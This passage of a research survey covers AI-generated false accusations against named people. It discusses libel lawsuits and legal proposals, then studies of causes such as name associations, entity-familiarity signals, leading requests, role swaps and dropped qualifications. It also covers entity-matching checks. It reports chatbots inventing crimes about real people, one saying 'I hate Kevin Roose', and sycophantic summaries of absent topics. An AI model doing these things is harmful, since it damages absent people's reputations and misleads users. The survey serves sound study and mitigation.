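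Volokh also looked for signs that developers had considered the risk. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 covers hate speech, advice on self-harm and help with planning attacks, but he found no reference in it to libel, defamation or reputation. He argues that a company working hard to prevent offensive but lawful output might not be acting reasonably if it ignores output that the law has long recognized as highly damaging.

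Volokh's other main proposal is that AI companies should filter out a false claim after the person it concerns complains. *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, also on The Volokh Conspiracy, discusses a man he calls R.R., about whom a chatbot had produced fake quotations and a federal prosecution that never happened. Once R.R. tells the company, an employee can confirm with a couple of database searches that the quotations don't exist. The company can then add the false claim to a table and, without changing the model itself, use a filter to compare later outputs with the table and remove matches before users see them. If the company does nothing and its system keeps producing the claim, that can amount to actual malice, because the company now knows that the claim is probably false.

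Such a filter would miss some rewordings and block some mentions of R.R. that are harmless. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and Edwards (2024) doubt that OpenAI could guarantee that a false claim would never return, partly because name-based filters are likely to fail. Volokh asks only for reasonable steps, and remarks that a company whose model scores near the 90th percentile on the bar exam might struggle to persuade a court that it can't detect one person's name in a claim about an embezzlement conviction.

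Volokh makes an exception for genuine disputes. If a credible source accuses somebody and the program relays the accusation accurately, he is inclined to think that the company shouldn't have to investigate who is right. The exception would cover many of the false accusations that a summary faithfully repeats.

Volokh gives little weight to general warnings. In a *Large Libel Models* post about disclaimers on The Volokh Conspiracy, he writes that a newspaper can't print that John Smith is a child molester and escape liability by adding that the story might be inaccurate. A user who accepts a chatbot's terms may give up their own right to sue, but not John Smith's. Some of the blog's readers replied that gullible users are really at fault. In *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, on the same blog, Volokh answers that libel law doesn't work that way, since even a notoriously unreliable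 gossip paper can be liable for carelessly reporting a conviction that never happened.

Two recent lawsuits connect his argument more closely to summarization. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes plaintiffs who say that AI summaries of published documents overstated the allegations in them, which would be the raised-certainty error. Volokh counts these as the eighth and ninth libel suits over AI output in American courts, and notes that newspapers face such claims quite often.

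Those who want separate treatment also argue that fewer errors overall will not be enough. Reason's *Large Libel Models* repeats a warning from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 that hallucinations "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". Users learn to trust a system that is usually right. A reader who has checked fifty summaries and found them accurate may not check the one that says police charged Orme.

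Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain why such claims are easy to believe. False reports read just like true ones, down to invented quotations from reputable newspapers. Most stories that look like this are true, chatbots get many facts right, and many people don't know that chatbots can make things up. In one example, ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets.

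Henderson and colleagues are more cautious than Volokh about how the law should respond. They oppose both broad immunity and broad liability for AI companies, and want the law to encourage targeted investment in mechanisms that make models more trustworthy. Defamation is one of three kinds of harmful output they analyze, alongside speech that forms part of a crime and speech that leads to someone's death.

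Nina Brown, another legal scholar, proposes using product liability instead of defamation law. A court would then ask whether the model's design made defamatory output likely, and would not need to find a guilty state of mind. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, Brown argues that AI developers will almost never have the intent that defamation law requires.

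#### Accusations that count as damaging in themselves

Libel law has long treated accusations of crime differently from most other false statements. A plaintiff usually has to show that a false statement caused some loss. Under the doctrine of defamation per se, however, some kinds of statement are considered damaging in themselves, so the plaintiff need not prove a specific loss. These traditionally include accusations of serious crime and claims that a person has a loathsome disease or is unfit for their profession. Starbuck sued Google on this basis. According to Adams, Google replied that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, should govern the case and would require him to show damages.

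The doctrine exists partly because reputational harm is hard to trace. An employer who reads that an applicant has a fraud conviction can hire somebody else and never say why. The doctrine therefore classifies a statement by its content, without first measuring its effects. A separate test for accusations would do the same, since the person running it could label "Orme was charged with theft" as serious without finding out who read it.

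It is uncertain how much of this tradition will survive. Goldberg, who reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell, cites a 2023 draft of the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. The draft would give only a nominal sum to plaintiffs who bring no specific evidence of harm. Goldberg expects that someone who can prove they lost a job because of a chatbot's false accusation would have a strong claim, while someone who knows only that a certain query produces the accusation would have a weak one. Volokh worries about too much liability, but Goldberg thinks it may be more reasonable to fear too little.

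#### Gossip about someone who isn't there

Volokh argues that "rumor and gossip can be quite damaging, and can therefore be actionable" (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1*, 2025). He is responding to a possible defense of AI companies, that sensible people treat a chatbot's output as no better than rumor. Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, treat such output as actual gossip.

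Krueger and Osler define gossip as requiring a speaker, a hearer and an absent third person. The information must go beyond common knowledge, and it usually suggests that the absent person has broken some norm. "Orme, convicted of fraud in 2015, runs the fund" meets all of these conditions when a chatbot writes it for a neighbor. Krueger and Osler stress that chatbots are not conscious and have none of people's motives for gossiping. They use the word because it draws attention to a particular kind of harm.

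A chatbot that tells someone eating rocks is healthy harms the person it misleads. Gossip may leave that person unharmed and instead damages the person discussed, who may lose work, suffer shame, or end up on what Krueger and Osler call a "soft" blacklist without knowing it exists. They call these harms "technosocial harms" because they begin online and continue in job interviews, loan applications and friendships.

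Krueger and Osler's main example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote in 2023 about a disturbing conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing. Other companies' chatbots later produced hostile descriptions of him, probably because articles about the Bing conversation had entered their training data. One description, from Meta's chatbot, ended with "I hate Kevin Roose". Krueger and Osler argue that human gossip is limited because people tend to doubt implausible stories and think less of whoever tells them, and that no similar reaction limits what passes from one AI system to another. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't estimate how often any of this happens.

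#### Defamation as a safety category

Some developers already treat defamation as a separate hazard. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, lists it among the twelve hazards in its AILuminate safety test, alongside hazards such as violent crime and hate. Meta's Llama Guard, a model that labels unsafe text going into or out of a chatbot, has had a defamation category since its third version, covering responses that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation.

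These categories show that a developer can give accusations their own label and score. But they come from safety testing, which usually involves sending a chatbot prompts that might draw out harmful text, rather than an article to summarize. "Verifiably false" is also a test of factuality. A program that checks "Orme was charged with theft" without the article can detect that the sentence would damage Orme, but not that the newspaper never reported a charge.

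### Warning readers, showing sources and correcting errors

OpenAI's defense in *Walters* first addressed how a reader would understand ChatGPT's output. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a statement is defamatory in Georgia only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Under that test, a warning can affect whether the output counts as a statement of fact, as well as showing that the company was careful. The ABA Journal reports that OpenAI's expert found "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags" in ChatGPT's output. The American Enterprise Institute notes that these included a specific warning that the model had no information about the period when the complaint was filed.

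Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about others. Judge Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent simply because it knows it can make a mistake, and cited the opinion of OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in trying to reduce errors. The general argument is that nobody can build a model that never errs, so a developer should work to reduce errors and tell users that some will remain, and users should check anything important.

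In Munich, Google pointed to its links, and in the Starbuck case it says its AI products come with a disclaimer. It also says it fixes problems. When Starbuck sued, a Google spokesperson said his claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard "that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). The dates Starbuck gives for the outputs contradict this.

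In *The First Stab Theory*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh himself sets out what he calls perhaps the strongest argument for protecting the companies. An AI answer can be a useful first step in someone's research, even if it contains mistakes, and the law already protects some first steps. A person who suspects a neighbor of beating his children can report it to the police without fear of a lawsuit, even if the suspicion is wrong, because the police will investigate before they act. On this argument, a chatbot's user, like the police, receives a lead and is responsible for investigating it.

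Volokh takes this argument seriously but doesn't accept it, because he expects many users to stop at the first answer. A patient who reads a false report of a doctor's malpractice will probably choose another doctor without checking. The patient loses nothing by this, but if enough patients do the same, they could ruin the doctor's practice. Police reports also have safeguards that AI answers lack, such as penalties for deliberate lies.

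Another argument for relying on warnings and corrections is that stricter rules have drawbacks, which Volokh also takes seriously. *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, considers how companies would respond if any false accusation could lead to a lawsuit. Even a company that won would pay heavily to defend itself, and juries might decide that the best available design was still unreasonable. Companies would then limit what their systems write about real people, including true statements. OpenAI could afford the lawyers and insurance, but a new competitor might not be able to.

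Correction after notice is supposed to avoid this, because the company only has to act on the false claims it hears about rather than predict every one. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, would write this into Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Most legal scholars think Section 230 doesn't cover text that a company's own model writes. Under the institute's proposal, an AI company would lose protection only if several conditions were all met, including that the claimant showed concrete harm and that the company failed to act within a reasonable time after adequate notice. This resembles Volokh's filter for known falsehoods, but Volokh also leaves room for suits over careless design, which a plaintiff could bring without first warning the company.

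European data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected or erased. Binns and Edwards think this may protect people better than libel law, which focuses on damages for past false statements and does less to prevent new ones. They add that researchers are still working out whether developers can technically comply.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes special rules for AI on broader grounds. He argues that legislators can't foresee how a technology will develop, and that early rules tend to lock in current designs and favor the large companies that help draft them. He would leave courts to apply general law to cases as they arise. This argument against new statutes doesn't excuse AI companies from existing libel law.

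#### Whether machine output states anything

A few scholars question whether a model's output contains claims about people. Dan Burk, whom Binns and Edwards quote, calls the text of language models "asemic", meaning that its symbols have only the meaning a reader supplies. On this account, models are not designed to match their output to the world. If "Orme was charged with theft" is only a likely string of words, the only assertion about Orme comes from a reader who takes it as news.

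An English judge gave a search engine similar protection, though for a different reason. In 2009 a training company complained that Google's search snippets, the short extracts under each link, put words like "scam" next to its name. The judge, David Eady, held that Google was not the publisher of the snippets because software had produced them without human review and Google had no simple way to make sure the words never appeared again. Binns and Edwards recognize the similarity to chatbots but doubt that the ruling still carries much weight. The Court of Appeal later held that Google could become a publisher of material on its blogging service once somebody had notified it, and an Australian court rejected Eady's reasoning because search engines "operate precisely as intended by those who own them".

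Binns and Edwards also argue that it is hard for companies to claim speech protection for automated output and then deny that the output can damage a reputation. Google has persuaded several American courts that its search results deserve some of this protection. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), Volokh similarly argues that AI output is probably protected speech and, like other protected speech, remains subject to libel law.

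Krueger and Osler share Burk's premise but draw the opposite conclusion. They agree with philosophers who call chatbot text "bullshit" in a technical sense, meaning text produced without concern for whether it is true. They think calling it that puts responsibility on the people who designed the system, whereas "hallucination" makes an error sound like an accident that happened to the machine.

### Where the views part

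Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much a useful tool may cost a stranger's reputation, and no experiment will settle them. Others depend on facts that researchers can test:

- Do fabricated accusations have the same causes as other unsupported claims? If they do, reducing errors in general should reduce accusations too. If they have causes of their own, such as confusion between people with the same name, the total could fall while accusations stay as common as before.
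- Can an automatic check detect them? Volokh's idea of rechecking accusations before release depends on software that can find an accusation and compare it with the source. If checks fail on exactly these sentences, developers will have to rely more on human review or on complaints.
- How often do they happen? Rare accusations are hard to measure separately, but a small rate across billions of summaries could still affect many people.
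- Do retrieval and citations prevent them, or at least help readers notice them? Google's defense assumes that a link gives readers a real chance to find the mistake. That requires the linked page to be the right one, and somebody to open it.
- What happens when developers score accusations more heavily than other errors? Models might make fewer false accusations. They might also start to leave out true ones, so that a summary of an article about a real conviction no longer mentions it.

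## Why models attach false claims to named people

If a model invents a criminal charge for the same reasons it invents the day an event happened, halving all errors will probably halve the accusations too. Researchers have traced several causes of unsupported claims, but mostly by studying other errors, such as wrong nationalities, made-up sports and opinions restated as facts. Their experiments suggest how each of the four kinds of accusation could arise, and a few give reason to think errors about people are a special case.

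### Training summaries that went beyond their articles

The oldest explanation is that models learned to add facts from training examples whose summaries contained facts missing from the articles. Before chatbots, researchers usually trained summarizers on articles paired with human-written summaries. One popular collection, XSum, contains 226,711 BBC articles. It uses each article's introductory sentence as the summary and the remaining text as the document to be summarized. Journalists don't always repeat the introduction's details later in the article, so the summary may contain a name, a year or a job title that appears nowhere in the remaining text.

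In their 2020 study, Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check 500 of the journalists' sentences against the articles. All three marked at least one unsupported word in 76.9 percent of the sentences. For the four systems trained on this collection, the figure was between 73.1 and 79.3 percent.

Suppose a training article about a burglary doesn't give the burglar's age, but its summary does because the journalist knew it. Training makes that summary more probable, so the model learns to include an age whether or not the article has one. Given a new article without an age, it writes a plausible number based only on that pattern. If the missing detail is a previous conviction, the result is an invented event, such as the 2015 fraud falsely attributed to Orme. The same process can produce a wrong name, such as the "Nigel" that one system put in front of "Goldsmith".

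The systems can't simply have learned to misuse an article's own material from their training examples, because the journalists' sentences had errors of that sort in only 7.4 percent of cases, while the systems had them in 16.9 to 19.9 percent. One system, which could copy words directly from the article, added outside material least often but misused the article's own material most often. Both differences were small, but they make sense together, because a copied name always comes from the article but can still be attached to the wrong verb, which can swap people's roles.

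Current chatbots learn to summarize from a much wider range of examples. Developers don't publish most of these, so outsiders can't tell how many contain facts that aren't in the source documents. Training can also encourage invention by scoring a lucky guess higher than an admission of ignorance.

### Associations learned with a name

A summary can also be wrong when the source is clear. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, changed only the names in short biographies. These were the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about more than nine thousand people of fifteen nationalities, and each one stated the person's nationality.

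One paragraph described Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who won the French 100 metres title five times. The researchers replaced his name with Naoki Tsukahara and gave the paragraph to a version of BART trained on XSum. According to the summary it produced, Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother, but the paragraph contained nothing about his birthplace or parents. The model may have added the French mother because the paragraph included the word "France".

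Ladhak and colleagues sampled 400 altered paragraphs for each pair of countries. They counted an error when the summary gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. The table gives the percentage of summaries with this error, by the origin of the new name. For the second and third rows, they limited how much of BART they adjusted when training it to summarize. PEGASUS is another summarizer from the same period.

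| Summarizer | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fully retrained | 2.83 | 13.08 | 27.10 | 3.66 |
| BART, small added modules retrained | 2.06 | 8.14 | 12.76 | 1.37 |
| BART, last layer retrained | 0.71 | 3.04 | 11.58 | 1.03 |
| PEGASUS | 0.62 | 1.37 | 4.57 | 1.60 |

To find the source of the errors, the researchers tested versions of the models that had not yet been trained to summarize. They had each one complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" with a country. BART picked the right country for 71 percent of the Asian names but only 14 percent of the names from the Americas. Across the fifteen countries, the more often a model guessed nationality correctly from the name alone, the more often the summarizer built on it overrode the article. The correlation was about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS, where 1 would be perfect.

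BART might have made these errors because it had memorized these people's Wikipedia pages, so Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. The error rate was 26 percent for Chinese names and 32 percent for Vietnamese names, compared with 4 percent for German names and 2 percent for French names. Much of the effect therefore comes from the kind of name, and it can occur without the model having been trained on any text about the person.

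This is good evidence that learned knowledge can override a source, and it suggests how the invented-event error could happen. If a name often appears near the word "fraud" in the training text, a model is more likely to write "convicted of fraud" in a summary that mentions the name, even when the article has nothing to do with fraud. The model could pick up such an association from reports about the person, reports about someone else with the same name, or news coverage of a whole group of people.

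But findings about nationality may not apply to crime, because many names suggest a person's nationality, while almost none indicate whether someone has committed fraud. Since the errors rose with the strength of the association, the effect should be strongest for people whose names already appear in text about crimes, whatever their role, and weaker for an unknown fund manager. The case of Martin Bernklau, the German court reporter, fits this prediction but is poor evidence for it, because Copilot was also searching the web and may have found the same articles there.

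Two other studies link bias in summaries to material the model adds. *Investigating Gender Bias in News Summarization* (2023) found no evidence that models give people more or less prominence because of their gender, but the bias that did occur often came with hallucinations. This suggests that a model that kept to the article would have little opportunity to be biased in this way. *AdvSumm* (2025), which uses the same name-swapping test to evaluate a training method for reducing bias, likewise attributes the nationality errors mainly to words the model adds.

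*NameBERT* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,041 factual questions whose correct answers are people's names. The model got about a third of them right. Its wrong answers had roughly the same mix of national origins as the right ones, so it wasn't, for example, replacing Japanese names with English ones. This differs from what Ladhak and colleagues found but doesn't contradict it, because the test provided no source and the model had to supply the name itself. The difference suggests that the pattern they found is specific to what a model adds to a name it has been given.

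### Names that a model treats as familiar

A chatbot with no information about a person should decline to answer questions about them. Researchers have found some of the internal signals that control whether it declines, and those signals depend on whether the name is familiar.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for differences between the two groups using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the numbers inside a model into separate signals. One signal was active almost only on known names, such as "LeBron James", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist. The same two signals worked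 across all four categories.

The researchers then changed the signals to test whether they affected the answers. Turning up the unknown-name signal made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name signal reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in larger models.

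In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a related mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online papers on how models work internally. A "can't answer" signal seems to be active by default whenever a user asks the model a question, and a familiar name suppresses it. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologizes when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it has no information on. When the researchers artificially activated the signals for a known answer, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

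They also studied an error that occurred without any interference. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-name signals, which was enough to block the default refusal even though the model couldn't produce a correct title. The model declined to answer when the researchers strongly suppressed those signals. It also declined, without interference, when asked about a less famous researcher.

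On this account, a model is more likely to make a false claim about someone when it has seen the name often enough to treat it as familiar but lacks the fact the user wants. That combination is more common with minor public figures than with celebrities or complete strangers. The account doesn't cover every case, since Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, was a private person.

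It is also unclear how much of this applies to summaries, because a model summarizing the article about Orme is given the facts and doesn't need to decline anything. A link is plausible, though, because the unknown-name signal in Gemma weakened the parts of the model that fetch stored facts about an entity and carry them forward to the next word. If the same thing happens during summarization, stored facts are more likely to enter the summary when the name is familiar. For example, if the training text contained many reports about a Paul Orme who went to prison for fraud, his conviction could end up in a summary about the other Paul Orme.

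That would explain merged namesakes better than anything else here, but it is inferred from experiments on short questions. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that they had to make the signals much stronger than the model does on its own, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism. Search can also merge namesakes, independently of the model's memory, by returning the wrong person's pages.

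### Requests for something the source does not contain

Some false accusations begin when a user requests material that the model may not have had, as in the Munich search about a fraud scheme and Frederick Riehl's request for a summary of a lawsuit.

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, asked five models to summarize what groups of two to ten documents said about a particular subtopic. In 250 cases, they chose a subtopic that fitted the general theme but that none of the documents discussed. They instructed the models to write "No insights found" if nothing was relevant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in as many as 79.35 percent of cases, and GPT-4o in as many as 44 percent. Meta's Llama 3.1 did best, correctly declining 71 percent of the time on news articles. Most models declined less often as the number of documents grew.

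The models here failed even though the instructions gave them the exact words to use when there was nothing to summarize. One explanation Belem and colleagues consider is sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with whatever a user seems to want. Asking for a summary of a subtopic implies that the source covers it. "Summarize what the article says about Orme's criminal record" implies that the article mentions a criminal record, and it specifies the kind of fact that would satisfy the request.

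But a model asked about an absent subtopic can fill the space with true material on a neighboring one instead of making something up. Belem and colleagues read more than 700 points from the summaries by hand, and most of the errors they found were harmless points that were off topic, repetitive, or too general to be informative. In news summaries, fabrications accounted for between 0 and 9 percent of each model's errors. These points came from the parts of the study where the subtopic did exist, so we can't tell from them what GPT-3.5 wrote in that 79.35 percent. The models are also at least two years old.

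The experiment therefore suggests only that a leading request makes a model likely to produce some kind of answer. An accusation also requires material to build on, such as a stored association or another company's bad reviews in the search results. That material could lead to an invented event or the wrong-person error. Requests that combine a real name with a suspicion may do the most damage, but Belem and colleagues did not use any.

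### Giving an act to the wrong participant

The swapped-roles error requires only two people in the source, and no outside facts. The closest experiment is *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates such systems. It studied the model that Apple uses to summarize notifications and messages on its devices. AI Forensics wrote short texts that deliberately left unclear which of two people a statement applied to, so a faithful summary would also leave this unclear.

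In 900 scenarios about social groups, Apple's model invented an association 15 percent of the time, and 72 percent of those associations followed a stereotype. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes several examples. In one text, one of two clients had tested positive, and the summary attributed the result to the gay client. In another, one of two panelists was unfamiliar with the topic, and the summary identified that panelist as the one with short stature. Another summary linked a Syrian student to terrorism.

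Random guessing between two people would match a stereotype about half the time, so a 72 percent match suggests that learned associations influenced the choice. A larger part of the study tested pronouns in more than 70,000 scenarios. When a text mentioned a nurse and a surgeon, for example, and a "she" that could be either, the model chose one person 77 percent of the time. Two-thirds of those choices followed gender stereotypes. According to The Decoder, the choices closely tracked the actual share of women in each profession in the United States. This is how a summarizer would behave if it filled gaps with whatever is most probable.

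AI Forensics ran the same social scenarios on Gemma3-1B, a Google model with about a third as many parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) as Apple's. Google's model invented associations in only 6 percent of scenarios, and 59 percent of those associations followed a stereotype. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives stereotyped associations in about 11 percent of scenarios for Apple's model and 3.5 percent for Google's. Associations that contradicted a stereotype or were unrelated to one appeared in about 4 percent and 2.5 percent. Most of the gap between the models therefore came from stereotyped associations, which do the most to confirm a prejudice and which the smaller model mostly avoided.

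AI Forensics acknowledges, according to AppleInsider, that it constructed the test's texts to probe for bias and that real messages may not be ambiguous in the same way. The people in the texts are types, such as "a Syrian student", so even the terrorism example does not falsely accuse an identifiable person. Both models are small enough to run on a phone, so their rates can't be applied to the large models behind chatbots and search engines.

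But news reports are often ambiguous in a similar way. "Reyes met Orme after he had moved the money" is clear only to a reader who knows that Reyes is a woman. When a sentence doesn't make clear who the offender is, a model summarizing it has to either keep the awkward wording or choose someone. The AI Forensics results suggest that the model will tend to choose whoever looks more like an offender in its training text.

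Stereotypes don't explain Bernklau's case so well. The articles presumably made clear that he was the reporter and someone else the defendant, and stereotypes about journalists don't include child abuse. The error seems to have come from names appearing close together, or from his name being the one in the query. Maynez and colleagues suspected that errors of this type come from a poor internal representation of the document, meaning that the system has the names and events but doesn't correctly link them. They were writing about much older systems, and the later work on stereotypes doesn't test their suspicion.

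### Lost qualifications

A false claim such as "Orme was charged with theft" can also arise when a summary drops the qualifications from a true statement. Apple's "Netanyahu arrested" alert went wrong in this way. The programmer Simon Willison understood Apple's notification summaries to come from a model with about three billion parameters that runs on the phone. The model AI Forensics later tested was the same size. Larger models may make this error too.

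Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found a similar pattern in three much larger systems. They collected 300 news articles, court documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They put five questions, from broad to very specific, to ChatGPT running GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents a user uploads. Twelve of the 40 responses contained at least one unsupported claim.

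Among these errors, the system more often repeated a claim from the documents without saying who had made it than invented people or got numbers wrong, both of which were rare. It stated a senator's opinion at a hearing about the dangers of TikTok as fact, and repeated worries that a newspaper had quoted from a source without attributing them. Even when it used softer phrases such as "is seen as", it left out who held the view. Belem and colleagues found the same error in their summaries, which could present one person's opinion as a general claim.

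Removing the accuser's name is often enough to make a faithful sentence about an accusation false. Hagar and colleagues didn't study accusations against people, and one author labeled all the responses, so 12 in 40 is a rough figure even for TikTok. But their result suggests that newer systems may produce accusations more often by overstating how certain a claim is than by inventing a crime. Lawyers for the plaintiffs who say that AI summaries overstated published allegations describe much the same thing.

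None of these studies isolated the cause. Length is an obvious candidate, since phrases like "according to prosecutors" take up space. Headlines in the training text may contribute, because headline writers drop such phrases too. Researchers could test the effect of length by having a model summarize the same crime reports at several lengths and counting how many qualifications it keeps at each. If length is the cause, the model should omit the most qualifications in notifications and the fewest in summaries of several paragraphs. If it omits them at the same rate at every length, the cause is how models handle other people's claims.

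### Reasoning that adds inferences

A language model's summary can also include conclusions that a reader might draw about Orme, as if the article had stated them. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) calls this "circumstantial inference" and defines it as information that a model infers from circumstantial evidence in a conversation, though no speaker states it. Such inferences are often right in a conversation, because speakers leave out what they both know, but the writer of a crime report may have left out a conclusion because it was unproven.

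Reasoning models might attach false claims to people more often, because the intermediate steps they write before answering give them room to speculate. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) describes one example, in which two models summarized a conversation about an accident. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mostly repeated the conversation in its intermediate steps. But it also added a detail about someone trying to reach a shopping mall, which the conversation did not seem to support, and included it in the summary. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without such steps, gave a short and accurate summary. This is a single example, and the paper calls the detail only a possible hallucination.

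Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. They had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations, from customer-service chats to long meetings. Another model then split each summary into separate facts and checked them against the conversation. The conversations supported 93.9 percent of the facts from the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 95.3 percent of those from the version without reasoning. The two DeepSeek models scored 95.7 and 96.2 percent.

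These small differences in score amount to larger relative increases in errors. Qwen's unsupported facts rose from 4.7 to 6.1 percent, an increase of nearly a third. The reasoning models also captured much more of the important content. DeepSeek-R1 covered 71.7 percent of the key facts and V3 only 60.1 percent, so a reader who wants to know what happened may still prefer R1's summary. The effect wasn't universal, since the two versions of GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, scored the same, as did OpenAI's GPT-5 and its older GPT-4o.

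*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reported a more favorable result for reasoning models. It compared three of them, including GPT-5, with GPT-4.1 on eight collections of texts, including news, chats, scientific papers and novels. GPT-4.1 does not reason before answering unless a prompt tells it to. GPT-5 scored highest for faithfulness. Prompting GPT-4.1 to reason in steps or revise its own drafts tended to make its summaries closer to human-written ones but less faithful. Allowing a reasoning model more intermediate steps did not reliably improve its summaries and sometimes made them less faithful.

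The two studies conflict less than they seem to. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ in much more than reasoning, so GPT-5's better score could have other causes. The Qwen comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning because it involves two versions of one model. Both studies support the view that extra reasoning doesn't by itself make a summary more faithful. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.

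It is not known whether the extra errors include accusations. Zhou and colleagues' overall scores don't show what the unsupported facts were about, and nearly all of them could have concerned delivery dates and meeting times. If a model did add an accusation, it would probably do so by stating its own guess with more certainty. For example, it might write "Orme controlled the fund, so police probably suspect him" among its intermediate steps, then summarize a text that includes that guess. "Police suspect Orme" would be faithful to that text but not to the article.

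### Whether accusations have causes of their own

These experiments show that models add, swap and overstate details, and that names and social groups affect some of what they add. None of the experiments counted fabricated accusations in summaries of complete documents about real people. It is a reasonable inference that the same processes produce false accusations of crime, since a model has no separate process for writing about crime.

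Methods that reduce a model's errors overall may not reduce false accusations to the same degree. The best figures on this come from the name-swapping experiment, though it measured wrong nationalities, not accusations. Retraining only small added modules in BART cut the overall rate of wrong nationalities from 12.87 to 6.71 percent, and the rate for Asian names, where the problem was worst, also fell by about half. Retraining only the last layer cut the overall rate further, to 4.55 percent, but the rate fell by 77 percent for European names and only 57 percent for Asian names, so the remaining errors were more concentrated on Asian names. The version with the retrained last layer also copied more of the article.

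Ladhak and colleagues conclude that such changes reduce the number of errors without changing which nationalities the errors favor, and that removing the bias may require changes to the original training. If false accusations follow the same pattern, general improvements would protect most people but might do less for those whose names are most strongly linked to crime in the training text, including court reporters, informants and the namesakes of offenders.

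The same remedy can affect each kind of error differently. A system that copies more of the source's wording will invent fewer convictions but still swap a witness for a defendant. A system that stops using associations learned in training may still turn "investigated" into "charged". This is a reason to count false accusations separately from other errors at least once, even for someone who thinks these accusations have no special cause.

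An existing method could test whether a change to a model reduces false accusations and other errors together. A researcher could take real court reports, swap the names of the defendant, the witness and the journalist, or insert the name of a well-known offender, and count how often summaries accuse the wrong person. The researcher would also count errors about dates and places in the same summaries, then repeat both counts after changing the model. People could check a few hundred articles by hand, but rare errors require tens of thousands, so a program would have to detect when a summary has accused the wrong person.

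## Checking names against the source document

The simplest automatic check tests whether the names in a summary also occur in the source. This check looked promising because early summarizers' most common errors were wrong names, numbers and pronouns, according to *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019). A program can also look up a name far more easily than it can decide whether an article supports a sentence.

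To run an entity check, a program called a named-entity recognizer marks the people, organizations and places in the summary. The check then searches the source for each name and computes the share it finds. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wrote this share as

precision = N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

where N(h) is the number of names in the summary and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those that also occur in the source. In one of their examples, a summary said that people in Italy and the Netherlands drink less coffee than people in the UK, but the article never mentioned the UK. Two of the three names have a match, so the summary scores 67 percent.

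The score depends on what counts as a name and what counts as a match. Nan and colleagues included people, organizations, places, buildings, nationalities and events, but left out dates and numbers because writers express them in too many ways. They accepted a match if any part of a name occurred in the source, so "Obama" would match "Barack Obama". When they checked ten human-written summaries by hand, they found no mistakes in identifying or matching names, but ten summaries are too few to reveal occasional failures.

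### Scoring the four faulty summaries

The table applies the check to the four faulty sentences about the auditor Dana Reyes and Paul Orme, who runs the fund. The middle column uses Nan and colleagues' rule. The last column uses a stricter rule, which requires the name to appear in the article exactly as it does in the summary.

| Sentence in the summary | Any part of the name may match | The whole name must match |
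|---|---|---|
| "Reyes is accused of taking £40,000." | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| "Orme was charged with theft." | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| "Orme, convicted of fraud in 2015, runs the fund." | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| "£40,000 is missing from a fund run by Mark Orme." | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

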